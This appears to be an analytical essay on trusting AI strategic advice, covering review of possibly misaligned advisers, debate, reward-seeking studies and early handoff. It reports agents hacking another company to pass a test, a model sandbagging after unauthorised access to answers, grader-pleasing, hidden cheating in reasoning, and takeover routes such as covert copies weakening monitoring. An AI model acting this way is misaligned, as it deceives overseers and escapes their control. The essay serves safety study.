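The advice window appears to be open for help that people can check, such as forecasts and warnings about security flaws. AI systems can already give useful help of this kind, and Anthropic and METR consider catastrophe from the models they assessed unlikely. But nobody has shown that AI systems are good enough at advising on which safety work to do or whether to delay a successor. Their growing ability to hack and coordinate is a reason to doubt that they will be good enough long before they could take over.

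### Whether weak judgment protects people

If AI systems are poor strategists, that weakness may be protecting people. Anthropic's early assessments relied partly on a similar idea. Its *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage. The report offered stronger reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable and undetected work than about single harmful acts.

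The Hugging Face agents had a method that would have earned full marks within hours, then spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't using. To pass a test, they broke into another company and caused a scandal, after which OpenAI deactivated and locked away the model most of them were running on. A system that wanted lasting power would have lost far more than it gained by doing this.

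Their belief in the check was reasonable, because the public version of the benchmark does penalise answers obtained that way, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out. But having 1,200 agents did not correct the mistake, since they had read the same material and probably reasoned about it in similar ways.

Having many agents helps much more with hacking than with strategy. If 700 agents each try to find a way into a system, only one has to succeed, and it will know that it has. But if the agents disagree about whether to stop hiding, they can't find out who is right without acting on one of their opinions. A large group of agents could therefore be very good at breaking into computers and still make poor decisions about what to do next.

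AI systems could get around this weakness in several ways. A system that can hack into its overseers' messages needs less judgment to predict what they will do. Fast agents can make up for mistakes if they correct them before anybody notices. How much judgment a system needs also depends on the judgment of the people opposing it. OpenAI was unaware that its own agents were attacking another company, so an opponent could have stayed ahead of it without exceptional judgment.

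A takeover might also require less cleverness than most people imagine. Agents could run a hidden group of copies inside an AI company and wait while the company kept supplying computing power, building better models and handing more of its work to AI systems. If the agents could bring the new models into the group and weaken the monitoring, people would be doing much of the work of the takeover for them. This plan depends more on patience and concealment than on cleverness. The agents in July mostly had no reason to hide from people, and it isn't known how well they would have hidden if they'd had a reason to.

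Weak judgment probably makes an AI's takeover attempt less likely to end in lasting control. But it did not prevent a serious attack, and it may not last, because companies train each new model to have better judgment. Overseers have more control over how quickly they notice and stop unauthorised activity than over the models' judgment. The most worrying incidents would be ones in which agents hide from people as persistently as these agents hid from a scorer, or in which a secret project passes from one generation of models to the next.

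## How to check advice from an AI that may be misaligned

People often defend AI advice by saying that somebody reviews it before anyone acts on it. They claim that a plan is easier to check than to devise, so people can judge advice they could not have written. They also claim that advice is safer than action, because reviewers can stop a bad recommendation before it does harm.

Checking advice can be easier than devising it and still not be reliable enough to keep anybody safe. A club chess player can assess a grandmaster's move more easily than find it, but will still misjudge many such moves. Even if checking were as hard as devising, a company could get some protection by rejecting every recommendation that its staff don't fully understand, though it would lose a lot of good advice.

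Review also does nothing about harm that comes from reading the advice, as with a self-fulfilling forecast that a rival will never cooperate.

### Whether a plan is easier to check than to devise

Yudkowsky argues that people could not check the plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he says that a system smarter than its users will consider options they would never think of, and that its plans take effect in a world they only partly understand. If a plan is valuable because the system knows something people don't, they can't use their own knowledge to work out what the plan would do. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

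Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered in 2022 that ordinary research and development shows the opposite. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and testing a computer chip is much easier than designing it. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and futurism, though he admitted he had less objective evidence there. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on one decisive act, writing in a passage quoted by Carlsmith that "no particular act needs to be pivotal". If many modest contributions can add up to safety, each may be simple enough to check.

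In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth challenges the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. People who believe it often have in mind a class of mathematical problems called NP, such as solving certain sets of equations, whose answers are quick to check but may be hard to find. Wentworth points out that NP is a poor guide to problems in general because, by definition, it includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is that anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

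A commenter replied that customers don't need to judge every possible program, because they can send back any that doesn't obviously do what they asked. Similarly, a company could insist on recommendations whose merits are obvious. But a dishonest adviser can search for bad plans that look obviously good. Another comment argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty.

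The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that people can delegate work to AI if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. This seems right for most advice, because a company can tolerate an adviser that risks getting caught each time it cheats and can do only limited damage when it succeeds. It seems wrong for a decision the company can't undo, because catching the adviser's next deception would be too late.

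One commenter argued that people can usually confirm a correct report of a security hole in a program, even if finding the hole is very hard, and that AI systems could write the reports. The commenter had looked at results from a contest for writing harmful code that appears innocent, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once somebody had explained them. Others objected that confirming one flaw after another never shows that none remain. They also noted that juries are notoriously unreliable, even though each side's lawyers point out the faults in the other's case.

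Someone who claims to have found a security flaw in a program can prove it by exploiting the flaw. Strategic advice can rarely be proven right or wrong this way, so when two AI systems disagree about a rival, leaders usually have to weigh each side's evidence and arguments.

Christiano's examples therefore support checking some parts of strategic advice, but not the final judgment. His claim about less exact fields looks doubtful, at least for AI safety. The researchers in TASTE at first agreed about research proposals only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they can't all have been good at recognising the better one. Even in mathematics, experts accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, which Kempe wasn't trying to hide.

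Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems far more capable than people, and by the time those exist the advice window would probably have closed. But he also points out that people could not foresee every effect of a plan by a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them, and this applies to earlier systems too. Companies take advice from clever outsiders anyway, because they can usually survive being fooled.

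### Four kinds of advice

How well people can check advice depends on what would show whether it is right. The table sorts statements that a company might find in a memo about training a successor.

| Kind of advice | Example | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | "There is a 70% chance that our rival will release a comparable model by 1 March." | Wait for the date and score it, along with many others | The adviser may be accurate on everything except the question that matters |
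| Factual premise | "Our safety tests caught 19 of the 20 defects that engineers planted." | Look up the records | The adviser may leave out other facts |
| Argument an expert can follow | "The rival's new chips arrive in June, so it can't start a larger training run before then." | Ask an expert to go through each step | A step may contain a subtle error, or the argument may ignore an alternative |
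| Judgment on a one-off choice | "Starting now is better than waiting six months." | Nothing settles it in time | The reviewers can only compare it with their own judgment |

A memo recommending that the company start now might contain all four statements. The company's leaders could look up the test records the same day, have an engineer examine the argument about chips within a week, and score the forecast in March. But they would have to decide before learning whether starting now was the better choice, and they might never find out.

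Reviewers can see how much they are taking on trust by separating the facts in a memo from the adviser's judgments. The adviser's judgment adds little risk if the conclusion follows almost directly from facts they can look up. But checking the facts does little to show whether a conclusion is sound when it depends on how the adviser weighs a rival's intentions against the value of more testing.

A memo can also mislead without containing any false statement. Suppose the engineers planted only the kinds of defects that the tests were built to find. The figure of 19 out of 20 would be correct, and a reviewer who checked it would find nothing wrong. Before reading the memo, reviewers can list the facts they would need and then check which are missing, but this only protects against omissions they can anticipate.

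Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Most people who consult a string theory textbook can't check the physics, but they know that professors wrote it and have reason to think the professors were trying to get it right. When an AI's advice is a one-off judgment, reviewers have to rely on evidence about the process, such as how developers trained the system and how it behaves when people can check its work. Carlsmith notes that this evidence may be harder to get for AI systems than for human colleagues, whose good faith people can often take for granted.

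### Honest mistakes and deliberate steering

In his essays on getting AI systems to help with safety, Carlsmith separates two reasons why their work might be bad. An *evaluation failure* happens when people can't get good work out of a capable system because they can't judge its work well enough. They may reward answers that cheat or flatter them, or be unable to tell whether an answer is good. *Differential sabotage* happens when a system that wants power deliberately does worse at safety work than at other work, because it doesn't want the safety work to succeed.

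Poor checking makes sabotage easier, but better ordinary checks may not be enough to stop it. Honest mistakes occur where a task is difficult or the adviser lacks information, regardless of which memos reviewers plan to read closely, so a random sample gives reviewers a fair idea of how many errors the rest contain. A system that is steering its users will put the harm where it expects the review to be weakest. If reviewers start to check cost estimates more closely, it can put the harm in another part of its advice.

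Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are harmful. Reviewers reject 80% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 20% of the 90 good ones. They accept 2 harmful recommendations and 72 good ones. Review has cut the share of harmful advice from 10% to under 3%, but it has also discarded 18 good recommendations.

Now suppose all the harm lies in areas where the reviewers catch only 30% of it. They accept 7 harmful recommendations out of 79, or nearly 9%, which is hardly better than accepting everything. The table also shows the effect of adding a second, independent reviewer with the same abilities who can also veto any recommendation.

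| Review | Harmful recommendations accepted | All recommendations accepted | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% of the harm | 2 | 74 | 2.7% |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 7 | 79 | 8.9% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 80% | 0.4 | 58 | 0.7% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 30% | 4.9 | 62.5 | 7.8% |

Adding a reviewer works well against honest mistakes but poorly against harm in areas where every reviewer is weak. The last row is also too favourable, because it is based on the assumption that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both miss the same seven recommendations, the second reviewer only rejects more good advice.

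Advice is therefore safer than action to the extent that reviewers catch the harmful recommendations this particular adviser would make. Overseers can't tell from past reviews what share of them reviewers catch, because they don't know what reviewers missed, but they can estimate it by planting harmful recommendations among the real ones. For research, Carlsmith similarly suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments to see whether people who can't spot them unaided do better with AI help. Overseers need to plant a fair number of recommendations, because if reviewers catch eight of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

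Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee. A manager might worry about ordinary mistakes, or about an employee who tries to get good reviews without doing good work. A manager who suspected that the employee wanted the company to fail would need much stricter standards. Such an employee would try to hide the damage long after the review, and might pass up an easy chance to cheat for a better review in order to seem trustworthy. Carlsmith notes that science has a good record of catching errors, but has rarely had to cope with many researchers trying to mislead their colleagues.

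Overseers who suspect an AI is steering them should therefore make their checks hard to predict and examine their weakest areas most closely. They can also list in advance the recommendations that would most help a misaligned system, such as less monitoring, more computing power for AI systems or a successor built in a hurry, and ask for stronger evidence before accepting them. A capable system might pursue the same result by a less obvious route, but that route would be longer.

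A system can also hold back good advice. Carlsmith calls this sandbagging, and it can be harder to catch than bad advice because reviewers may find nothing wrong with what they receive. Anthropic has documented a related case. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

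It would be a warning sign of sabotage if an AI adviser gave excellent advice about rivals' products but strangely mediocre advice about its own company's safety tests. An honest adviser might show the same pattern, though, because developers find it easier to train systems on work they can score.

### Advisers that learn to please

Harmful errors can become concentrated where reviewers miss them, even if the adviser doesn't intend this. If developers reward a system whenever reviewers accept its advice, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and keeps those they miss. The reviewers' success rate may then fall from 80% towards 30% while the advice appears to improve. Bowkis and colleagues warn of this kind of result in alignment research, where systems that are not scheming could still produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments.

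*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks for direct evidence that models learn to follow whoever scores them. The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. A model trying to do what its developers intend and one trying to get a high score behave identically as long as the scoring is right, so the team gave the models false beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

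They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Honesty depended far more on what the grader was said to reward in a version from late in the run than in an earlier one. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

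These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. The shift towards the grader also varied by task. However, Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more training with graders, because working out what the grader will reward works on many different tasks.

The people who approve an AI adviser's advice act as its grader. An adviser that has learned to seek approval would recommend haste or caution depending on which the leaders seemed to want. Its good behaviour would depend on somebody checking, so its record would be least reliable in the situations that matter most, such as when people later let AI systems decide without waiting for review.

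Asking a possibly misaligned AI about its motives may not reveal them. When researchers openly set the grader's wishes against the users', some models recognised that they were being tested and sided with the users because they thought the test rewarded that.

#### Reading the system's working notes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so reviewers can check that reasoning as well as the finished memo. In the promise experiment, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were choosing what the grader would reward. But in tests designed to reveal this behaviour, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts and acted to please the grader in about 40%, so they must sometimes have done this without writing down the motive.

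Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against the bad intentions in its reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. Yudkowsky had predicted in *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts would partly produce bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

A company that wants AI advice should treat the AI's working notes differently from its memo. The company's leaders will inevitably judge the memo by whether its reasons persuade them, so over time the reasons will tend to become persuasive. The notes can stay useful for longer if nobody rewards or punishes the AI for what they contain.

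### What happens when AI systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to oversee AI systems more capable than their judges. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that each system will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer the experimenters assigned. Consultancy resembles the situation of a company that has one AI adviser and doesn't know whether to trust it.

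*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early results on debate, which were mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan's team let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setup, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. That same year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind found that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

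Strategic advice can resemble either experiment. An adviser that has read thousands of documents the leaders haven't seen is like Khan's debaters, and an opponent can quote the passage the adviser left out. If both sides and the judge have the same facts and disagree about what a rival will do, the situation is more like the experiment in which debate gave no reliable advantage.

#### People judging debates

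Two more recent experiments tested people who start with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited participants with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements on each subject, with one true statement and one false one in each pair. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments with people had 507 participants.

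People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favors debate, since the people who saw debates started lower and had more room to improve. Debate seems to have corrected many false beliefs without making people reliable judges. After a debate, they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

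The results for single advisers suggest that people risk accepting wrong advice. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the adviser argued for each statement in separate sessions, so it defended the false one as often as the true one. Participants' average accuracy didn't rise, as it should have if they could tell a good case from a bad one. We can't tell from the average whether they ignored the adviser or followed it equally in both directions, but either way they couldn't tell right advice from wrong. A company's leaders know more about their business than these participants knew about mirror life, but they may know just as little about how a new kind of AI system will behave.

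Having several people judge helped in one arrangement, a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussion could do harm in panels of similar judges, where those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A board whose members think alike should perhaps record their votes on an AI recommendation before they discuss it.

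#### AI systems judging debates

Companies will want AI systems to do much of the judging, because people are too slow to review everything. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

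Debate looks more useful for training models than these results suggest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge that its answers were correct. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model learned to convince it with wrong answers, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The team then had the same model also play a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, both the judge's verdicts and the solutions stayed accurate for much longer.

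Debate raised the best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because length impressed the judge. The team fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but that can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated point, and it might rule out the more careful arguments that strategy needs. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They could detect this because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems. A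 company that trained strategic advisers this way would have no such answers.

Debate also depends on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models that do little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals would probably give a company's leaders two fluent arguments but little help in deciding between them.

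The gap in ability between the overseer and the system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of oversight methods in four games, including debate and a wargame. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but every method became less successful as the system grew stronger. Debate will therefore probably be most useful early in the advice window, and a method that works on one generation of models is likely to work less well on the next.

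When debate helps with strategy, it may do so by turning a judgment into claims that people can check. Suppose one system recommends starting the successor now and another has to argue against it. The opponent may say that the safety tests covered only the defects they were designed to find. The leaders can check whether that is true, even if they can't tell which system has judged the rival more accurately.

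### Checks that overseers can use now

The simplest check is to keep a record of what each adviser said and what happened, with separate scores for each kind of question. A good record on ForecastBench is a reason to trust a system's forecasts of public events, but not much reason to trust its advice on its own successor. A clean record is weak evidence against rare steering. If a system steers one recommendation in a hundred at random, there is a 60% chance that 50 checked recommendations include none of the bad ones. If it steers only where nobody can check, the record will stay clean no matter how long it gets.

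Overseers can also put the same question to models from different developers, without showing any model the others' answers. If the answers differ, the overseers know where to look more closely. Agreement is less informative, because the models have learned from much of the same text through similar methods and may share the same mistakes. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently advanced systems could also cooperate against the people who use them to check one another. His example involves systems that can verify each other's commitments, an ability well beyond anything shown in tests. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already learned to work together without permission, so overseers should at least prevent an adviser and its reviewer from communicating.

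Overseers should ask for the reasons behind every recommendation, including what evidence would change it. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the advice, but reviewers can still test them, because a valid argument from true premises is sound regardless of who makes it or why. If the system's answer is that a delay in the rival's chips would change its recommendation, for example, the company can find out when they are due. Testing the stated reasons won't reveal arguments that the system deliberately left out, so another person or model should look for those.

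When overseers can't determine in time whether a judgment is correct, they can choose a first step that they can undo. The company could wait one month instead of committing to six, use that month to try its safety tests on new kinds of defect, and privately ask the rival whether it would pause too. The test results and the rival's answer would provide evidence about the adviser's claims. If the advice was wrong, the company would lose a month of its lead.

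Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A company can stop training a successor halfway through, but it can't recover a stolen copy of a model or make a rival forget an offer. A series of small steps can also lead a company to a position its leaders would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once, especially if the same adviser proposes each step. Leaders can reduce this danger by deciding at the start how far they are willing to go, and by comparing their position at each review with that limit, not just with the previous step.

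## Whether to make AI systems better strategists on purpose

Because checking an AI system's advice can only catch some of the bad ideas, developers who want better ideas could try training AI systems to be better strategists. This training might also help a misaligned system plan against people. Whether it is worth doing depends on how far developers can improve the advice without also improving that kind of planning, and on what they do with the improved system.

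### Dai's hope for a pause

In early 2026, Wei Dai proposed training AI systems to be better strategists in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. A system with good enough strategic judgment might realise that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous because the system wasn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage it. It could then persuade people to pause and help them arrange the pause.

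Dai offers this as a plan for people who are fairly confident that AI systems of roughly human ability will be aligned, but who worry, for example, that nobody can align a superintelligence or that people will wrongly answer the philosophical questions that arise along the way. Dai notes that if the near-human systems are misaligned, the plan could make them better at taking over.

Dai had hoped to make AI systems better philosophers, on the theory that aligned systems would want to help align their successors but would reason too poorly to do it well. Dai now thinks this may be too hard. Dai acknowledges that strategy is also hard to check, but thinks it may be easier to improve than philosophy because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and because high-level strategy differs only in degree from simpler kinds that developers can train more easily.

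Some evidence suggests that ordinary training already produces strategic skill. In the simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading language models predicted what their opponents would do and chose when to act on their own signals and when to bluff. Their behaviour also changed with how the problem was framed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but turned aggressive when the game had a deadline. A company with a four-month lead would almost certainly have to mention a deadline when asking for advice, so it should check whether the recommendation changes when the deadline does.

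#### Advising against a successor and refusing to build it

Others have suggested that AI systems should refuse to work on more capable successors. Dai sees two problems with this. The systems may lack the judgment to see why they should refuse, just as many human researchers continue to work on AI capabilities. Companies could also probably correct a refusal with standard training, since it is a form of disobedience. In Dai's plan, people deliberately improve the systems' strategic judgment, and the systems then offer arguments and advice.

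Companies could also train away unwelcome advice. One commenter on Dai's post worries that developers might teach systems to be biased against accurate assessments of the risk. A company might want this because, as Redwood Research points out, a system that understood the situation well might tell employees that their own company was being reckless. The company could respond by training it not to say so, or by avoiding training that produces good judgment, which would leave its leaders with an adviser that consistently told them it was safe to go ahead.

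Advice to pause wouldn't show that a system is aligned, either. Ben Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* quotes David Manheim's observation that AI systems doing this research are building their replacements rather than improving themselves. The company will discard each model when it has a better one. A misaligned system could therefore recommend a pause to protect its own position. Its advice might still be right, but overseers shouldn't reward the system with more freedom.

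#### Whether the plan is needed, and whether it would work

Several commenters on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* doubt that anybody needs to train strategic competence on purpose. One thinks better general reasoning would be enough. If asked whether to slow down, a sensible system could observe that the people with the most relevant expertise disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track, so anyone who doesn't want to take a large risk should slow down. Another expects strategic competence to improve without deliberate training because it resembles what companies are already working on. If they are right, deliberate training would mainly bring forward something that was coming anyway, so it would add little benefit and little danger.

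A different objection is that many people already see that building superintelligence now is unwise, and lack only the ability to coordinate the world. On this view, one more good strategist would change little unless it had much more influence than they do. The commenter who raises this objection expects that when AI systems succeed in refusing to improve themselves, it will mostly be because they have taken over.

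Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* for working on trust in AI advisers as well as their skill. The paper argues that advisers with reliable and shared methods for finding the truth would probably identify existential risks and enable people to coordinate a response. If two rival companies consulted advisers whose reasoning both could inspect, each would know that the other had received the same warning. Goldhaber expects strategic competence largely to follow general capability, but thinks the auditing and institutions needed for shared trust won't appear by default. That seems right, because even an excellent adviser can't give a company's rival a reason to wait if the rival doesn't trust it.

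Others question whether a system would stay at the level Dai hopes for. It might quickly pass that level, or find a way to improve itself considerably with little risk to its own aims. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, a misaligned system works out how to align its successor to itself while withholding research that people could use to replace it. That system has excellent strategic judgment and sees the danger Dai wants AI systems to see, but it solves the problem only for itself.

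### Does judgment rise with general capability?

The best evidence on whether judgment improves without special effort is about a related skill, conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines this as reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no answer that anyone can practically verify, so people must rely heavily on argument. Much of strategy is like this, though a strategist also has to predict what particular people will do.

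Their index combines three tests. The largest, which counts for 60% of the score, compares how models and experts rate arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Another checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example that it never considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The third covers how a system should decide when it faces near copies of itself, or when someone can accurately predict what it will do.

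Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, where guessing scores 0 and the practical ceiling is about 91. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were not their companies' top scorers on this benchmark, though they were on many others. Conceptual reasoning therefore seems to improve with general capability, but the link is loose enough that developers might be able to improve it separately.

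Being a good strategist takes more than one skill. Opus 5 led the index but scored near chance on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety proposals, where Fable 5 did best. Training a system to judge arguments therefore might not make it better at choosing projects. One researcher rated nearly all of the arguments in the main test, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person. This is less worrying because Cooper and colleagues report that human raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with humans.

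### Relying on systems of about human ability

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, writing for Redwood Research, connect better AI judgment to the question of how a company in a hurry might safely "defer" to AI systems, which is close to full handoff. Greenblatt thinks that developers who do this should use systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, and probably no more capable than top human experts. More capable systems are more likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, and their work is harder to oversee.

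A more capable system would also work faster, but Greenblatt doubts that this would save much time. Suppose people need six months to make a handoff reasonably safe, and the systems must then do work that would take people five years. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish in three months, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish in under four days. The extra speed reduces the total from nine months to a little over six, but it means relying on a system that is harder to trust. The slower system could also spend some of its time studying whether to hand over to a more capable one.

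#### The basin of good deference

The first systems don't have to be perfect if they can improve on themselves. Greenblatt describes systems as being in a "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that their successors are more so, and to avoid causing a catastrophe in the meantime. Systems that start outside the basin, including scheming ones, would move further from it with each generation.

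In the earlier example, ten generations of AI systems each had a 90% chance of judging their successor correctly, so the chance that all ten were right was 35%. If each generation in the basin is instead half as likely to be wrong as the one before, the chance rises to 81%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the first two generations. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not confident about how hard it is to enter. Given a good start and about a month of lead time, Greenblatt thinks the systems have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks that follow.

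Greenblatt suggests that the first systems should match the judgment of top human experts in safety research. Those experts disagree strongly about what to do, so their judgment might not be good enough. Greenblatt replies that judgment at the poor end of the range of reasonable experts might make the work several times slower without ruining it, because AI systems could try many approaches at once and experiments would settle many of the disputes. This reply is persuasive for research, where a failed approach usually wastes only time, but less so for a decision to train a successor, which a company may get to make only once.

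If AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, Greenblatt suggests, people could hand over the rest and keep making those choices themselves until later systems could take over. AI would still advise on strategy while people decided, which is the arrangement considered here, but the delay would become a greater disadvantage as everything else sped up.

### The case for early handoff as a model

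A 2026 LessWrong post summarizes this argument in a diagram, and Greenblatt also makes the argument in the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*. The diagram is about a reasonably responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. A reckless rival may cause a catastrophe, or the company's own systems may be scheming and escape its control.

The company first trains larger models, then stops to test whether they are scheming, then has them work on the danger from the rival. It has to decide how much of its lead to use for training, how to divide the rest between testing and work, and how closely people should check the work. Larger models reason better, but they are also better at scheming, and training them leaves less time for testing and work. Closer checking makes scheming less dangerous but slows the work.

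The post then assumes that the rival is three months away from a runaway cycle of AI research, and that preparing for it would require 25 to 125 years of human intellectual progress. Fitting that progress into three months requires a speed-up of 100 to 500 times, provided the company spends all three months on the work. If testing the systems takes one of those months, the required speed-up rises to 150 to 750 times.

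AI systems might work that fast. The post assumes that they think 50 times as fast as people, that replacing 1,000 people with 100,000 AI workers multiplies output by 10 to 20, and that working around the clock multiplies it by 3. Together these multiply output by 1,500 to 3,000. If the work has to follow a single line of thought, the extra workers add nothing and output rises only 150 times, enough to do about 37 years of work in three months but not 125.

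This can succeed only if almost all of the work speeds up. If just 1% of the 25 years has to happen at human pace, that part alone takes three months. The post's list of tasks includes negotiating with the rival, dealing with governments and keeping people informed, none of which can go much faster than the people involved. So the calculation is much more believable for research than for diplomacy.

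Close human checking would also use up the time. The post's guess is that methods such as debate could let people supervise work at perhaps 10 times the normal speed but not 100. At 10 times, the company would get two and a half years of work in three months, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what it needs. The post therefore concludes that the company should hand off to its systems early, while they are weak enough for tests to show with some confidence whether they are scheming.

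Waiting could also trap the company. If it delays until its present systems no longer have time to finish the work, it has to train more capable ones. Training them uses up more of its lead, so it then needs systems that are more capable still.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much work is needed, and the post's author admits that the speed-up of 100 to 500 times isn't derived from anything. If the company needed only a tenfold speed-up, people might be able to supervise the work, and the argument for an unsupervised handoff would be much weaker. Some of the 25 years of work may also be unnecessary if the rival agrees to a pause.

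### How better reasoning could reduce the danger from scheming

The same model supports improving conceptual reasoning on purpose. If a company needs a certain quality of judgment before it can hand off, special training lets it reach that quality with a smaller AI system. The smaller system is worse at scheming and probably less likely to be scheming, and the company has more time left to test it.

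The table illustrates this with invented scores. The company needs a judgment score of 100. Without special training, all three abilities rise together. Special training adds 20 points to judgment, and half of that gain carries over to scheming.

| What the company does | General capability | Judgment | Skill at scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Special training, and stops as soon as judgment is good enough | 80 | 100 | 90 |
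| Special training, but goes on to the same general capability | 100 | 120 | 110 |

Special training makes the system less dangerous only if the company stops early. Even then, if all of the gain carried over to scheming, the system's scheming skill would be 100, so it would be no less dangerous than before. If the company doesn't stop early, any carry-over makes the system a more dangerous schemer.

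The LessWrong post predicts that only part of the gain will carry over to scheming, because scheming also requires other skills. A scheming system has to think without leaving a readable record, hide messages to its copies in ordinary text, and disguise its internal activity from monitoring tools. Learning to assess an argument about a rival's intentions does little to improve any of these skills. GPT-6 Astra apparently has difficulty hiding complex reasoning, which is some evidence that poor concealment is what currently limits systems' ability to scheme.

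Other parts of scheming do consist of judgment. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that improvements in logical reasoning apply in any domain, so they inevitably help a system reason about itself. They would help it recognise that it is an AI, understand its circumstances and so notice when someone is testing it. The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally, and it doesn't show how large the effect is. But its argument suggests that better reasoning could undermine the tests that an early handoff depends on.

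Some of the material for training conceptual reasoning could also make AI systems more dangerous. A system that learned to answer questions about how near copies of itself should decide would presumably be better at working out how those copies could cooperate without communicating. Fable 5 already answers 98% of these questions correctly in the test by Cooper and colleagues. Developers who want better advice about rivals could leave such questions out of training and lose little.

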